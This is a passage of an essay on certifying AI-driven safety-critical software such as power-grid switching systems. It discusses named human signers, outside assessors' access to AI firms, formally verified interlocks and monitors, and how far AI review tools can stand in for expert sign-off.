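Outside assessors don't have to fear dismissal, but they depend on the company for access. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Its chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. A district chimney sweep doesn't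 have to negotiate with the owner over which chimneys to see, and an AI assessor would need a similar right from the state.

### What a named signer adds

The best argument for requiring a signer despite these limits is that the signer can demand evidence. Some English hospitals couldn't see a manufacturer's safety documents until they had signed the contract. If the law barred the grid company from using the software without a signature, a vendor that withheld its test results would lose the sale. The signer could insist on seeing the failed tests as well as the passed ones, and on running tests the vendor had never seen.

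The signer can also refuse to sign, or approve the software for city networks but not for the mountain valleys. After a blackout, an investigator can ask a particular person why 3,000 situations seemed enough. In interviews for ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), 21 engineering executives, clients, insurers, licensing officials and others consistently held that engineers remain responsible for their work however much AI they use. That principle is easy to agree on, but the institute warns that AI is developing faster than standards and accepted practice. Without accepted practice, an investigator can show that a signer was careless only in fairly obvious cases.

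If a signer writes only that the software is safe, nobody can check the claim. An honest statement would name the version, the networks, the number of test situations and repetitions, the highest error rate compatible with the results, and the untested conditions. A nominal signer could invent such a statement, but an investigator could compare its figures with the test records.

### Where proof can replace judgment

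For some parts of the system, a machine-checked proof can give the signer much stronger evidence than a sample. An engineer writes a property in mathematical form, for example that the interlock never lets through a command to energise a section marked as under repair. A program then checks every step of an argument that the software always has that property. The proof covers every possible input, including those from an ice storm.

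Terrier distinguishes cases by how well engineers can specify what the software should do. Rules written by people have a precise meaning, so engineers can prove things about them, although very large sets of rules are difficult. Some learned systems, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, also have a mathematical specification. Proofs about these systems are possible in principle but can require enormous computation. For a learned system without a specification, engineers can still prove that small disturbances won't change its output. Terrier reports that both kinds of proof worked for a system that monitors anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms.

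A recommendation on which switches to operate is hard to specify completely, so the interlock is the most promising target for verification. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars, with a simple monitor that uses formally verified rules to watch a complex AI component and puts the car into a safe state when the component fails. The paper suggests that a monitor of the second-lowest safety level, B, could support an AI function that needs the highest, D. That looks optimistic, because ISO 26262 allows this split only if the AI component also reaches level B, and that component is hard to verify. For the switching software, it would be safer to build the interlock as if the AI gave no protection.

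Writing proofs used to be slow and expensive, but AI is making it faster and cheaper. Kelly and colleagues mention recent machine-checked AI work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, mathematics far harder than an interlock needs. The signer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checking program accepts only valid steps. The signer still has to judge whether the engineers proved the right property, and no proof can correct a wrongly entered crew location.

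### Finding enough signers

The 178 English health organisations that answered the survey on clinical safety reported 14,747 digital tools. If each tool took ten days of a signer's time a year, and a signer worked 200 days, they would need

14,747 × 10 ÷ 200 ≈ 740 signers,

or about four for each organisation. The average hospital trust has about a third as many safety officers. A compulsory rule would attract more people than the voluntary licence in Texas did, but they would need to understand both AI and a hospital ward or power grid. If only a dozen people in a country could approve switching software, a blind spot in one of them would affect many networks, much like a fault in a shared model.

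AI tools can take over some of the checking. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designed a floating foundation for a large wind turbine, with an automated reviewer scoring each candidate out of 100. The team sent the best one, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society, which checks offshore structures against technical rules. The society approved it in principle after three rounds of questions and some design changes. Detailed design and inspection during construction still have to be done.

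A single approved design can't establish Yu and colleagues' claim that their automated reviewer faithfully predicts professional judgment. They didn't submit any designs the reviewer had rejected, or a range of those it had passed. In addition, three of the reviewer's five scores, those for capacity, steel use and cost, are mainly economic. The result is better evidence that AI can produce a design fit for expert review than that it can replace the experts.

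For the switching software, an AI tool would be most useful for finding faults. It could simulate 100,000 storms, run the software through them and give the signer the ten worst recommendations. The signer could confirm each one with an ordinary power-flow calculation, without trusting the tool. A report that the tool found no faults deserves much less confidence, especially if the tool and the software use the same language model and could share its blind spots. Engineers Europe's position that nobody can delegate sign-off to a tool makes most sense when the tool reports no faults.

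Handing the routine checks to an AI tool could also reduce the number of future signers, because beginners learn from that work. The ACEC Research Institute warns that AI is changing how engineers develop professional judgment and that firms will have to rethink their training. A grid company could have trainees examine one update in five by hand before they see the tool's results. This would take longer, but it would train the next signers and show the company which faults the tool had missed.
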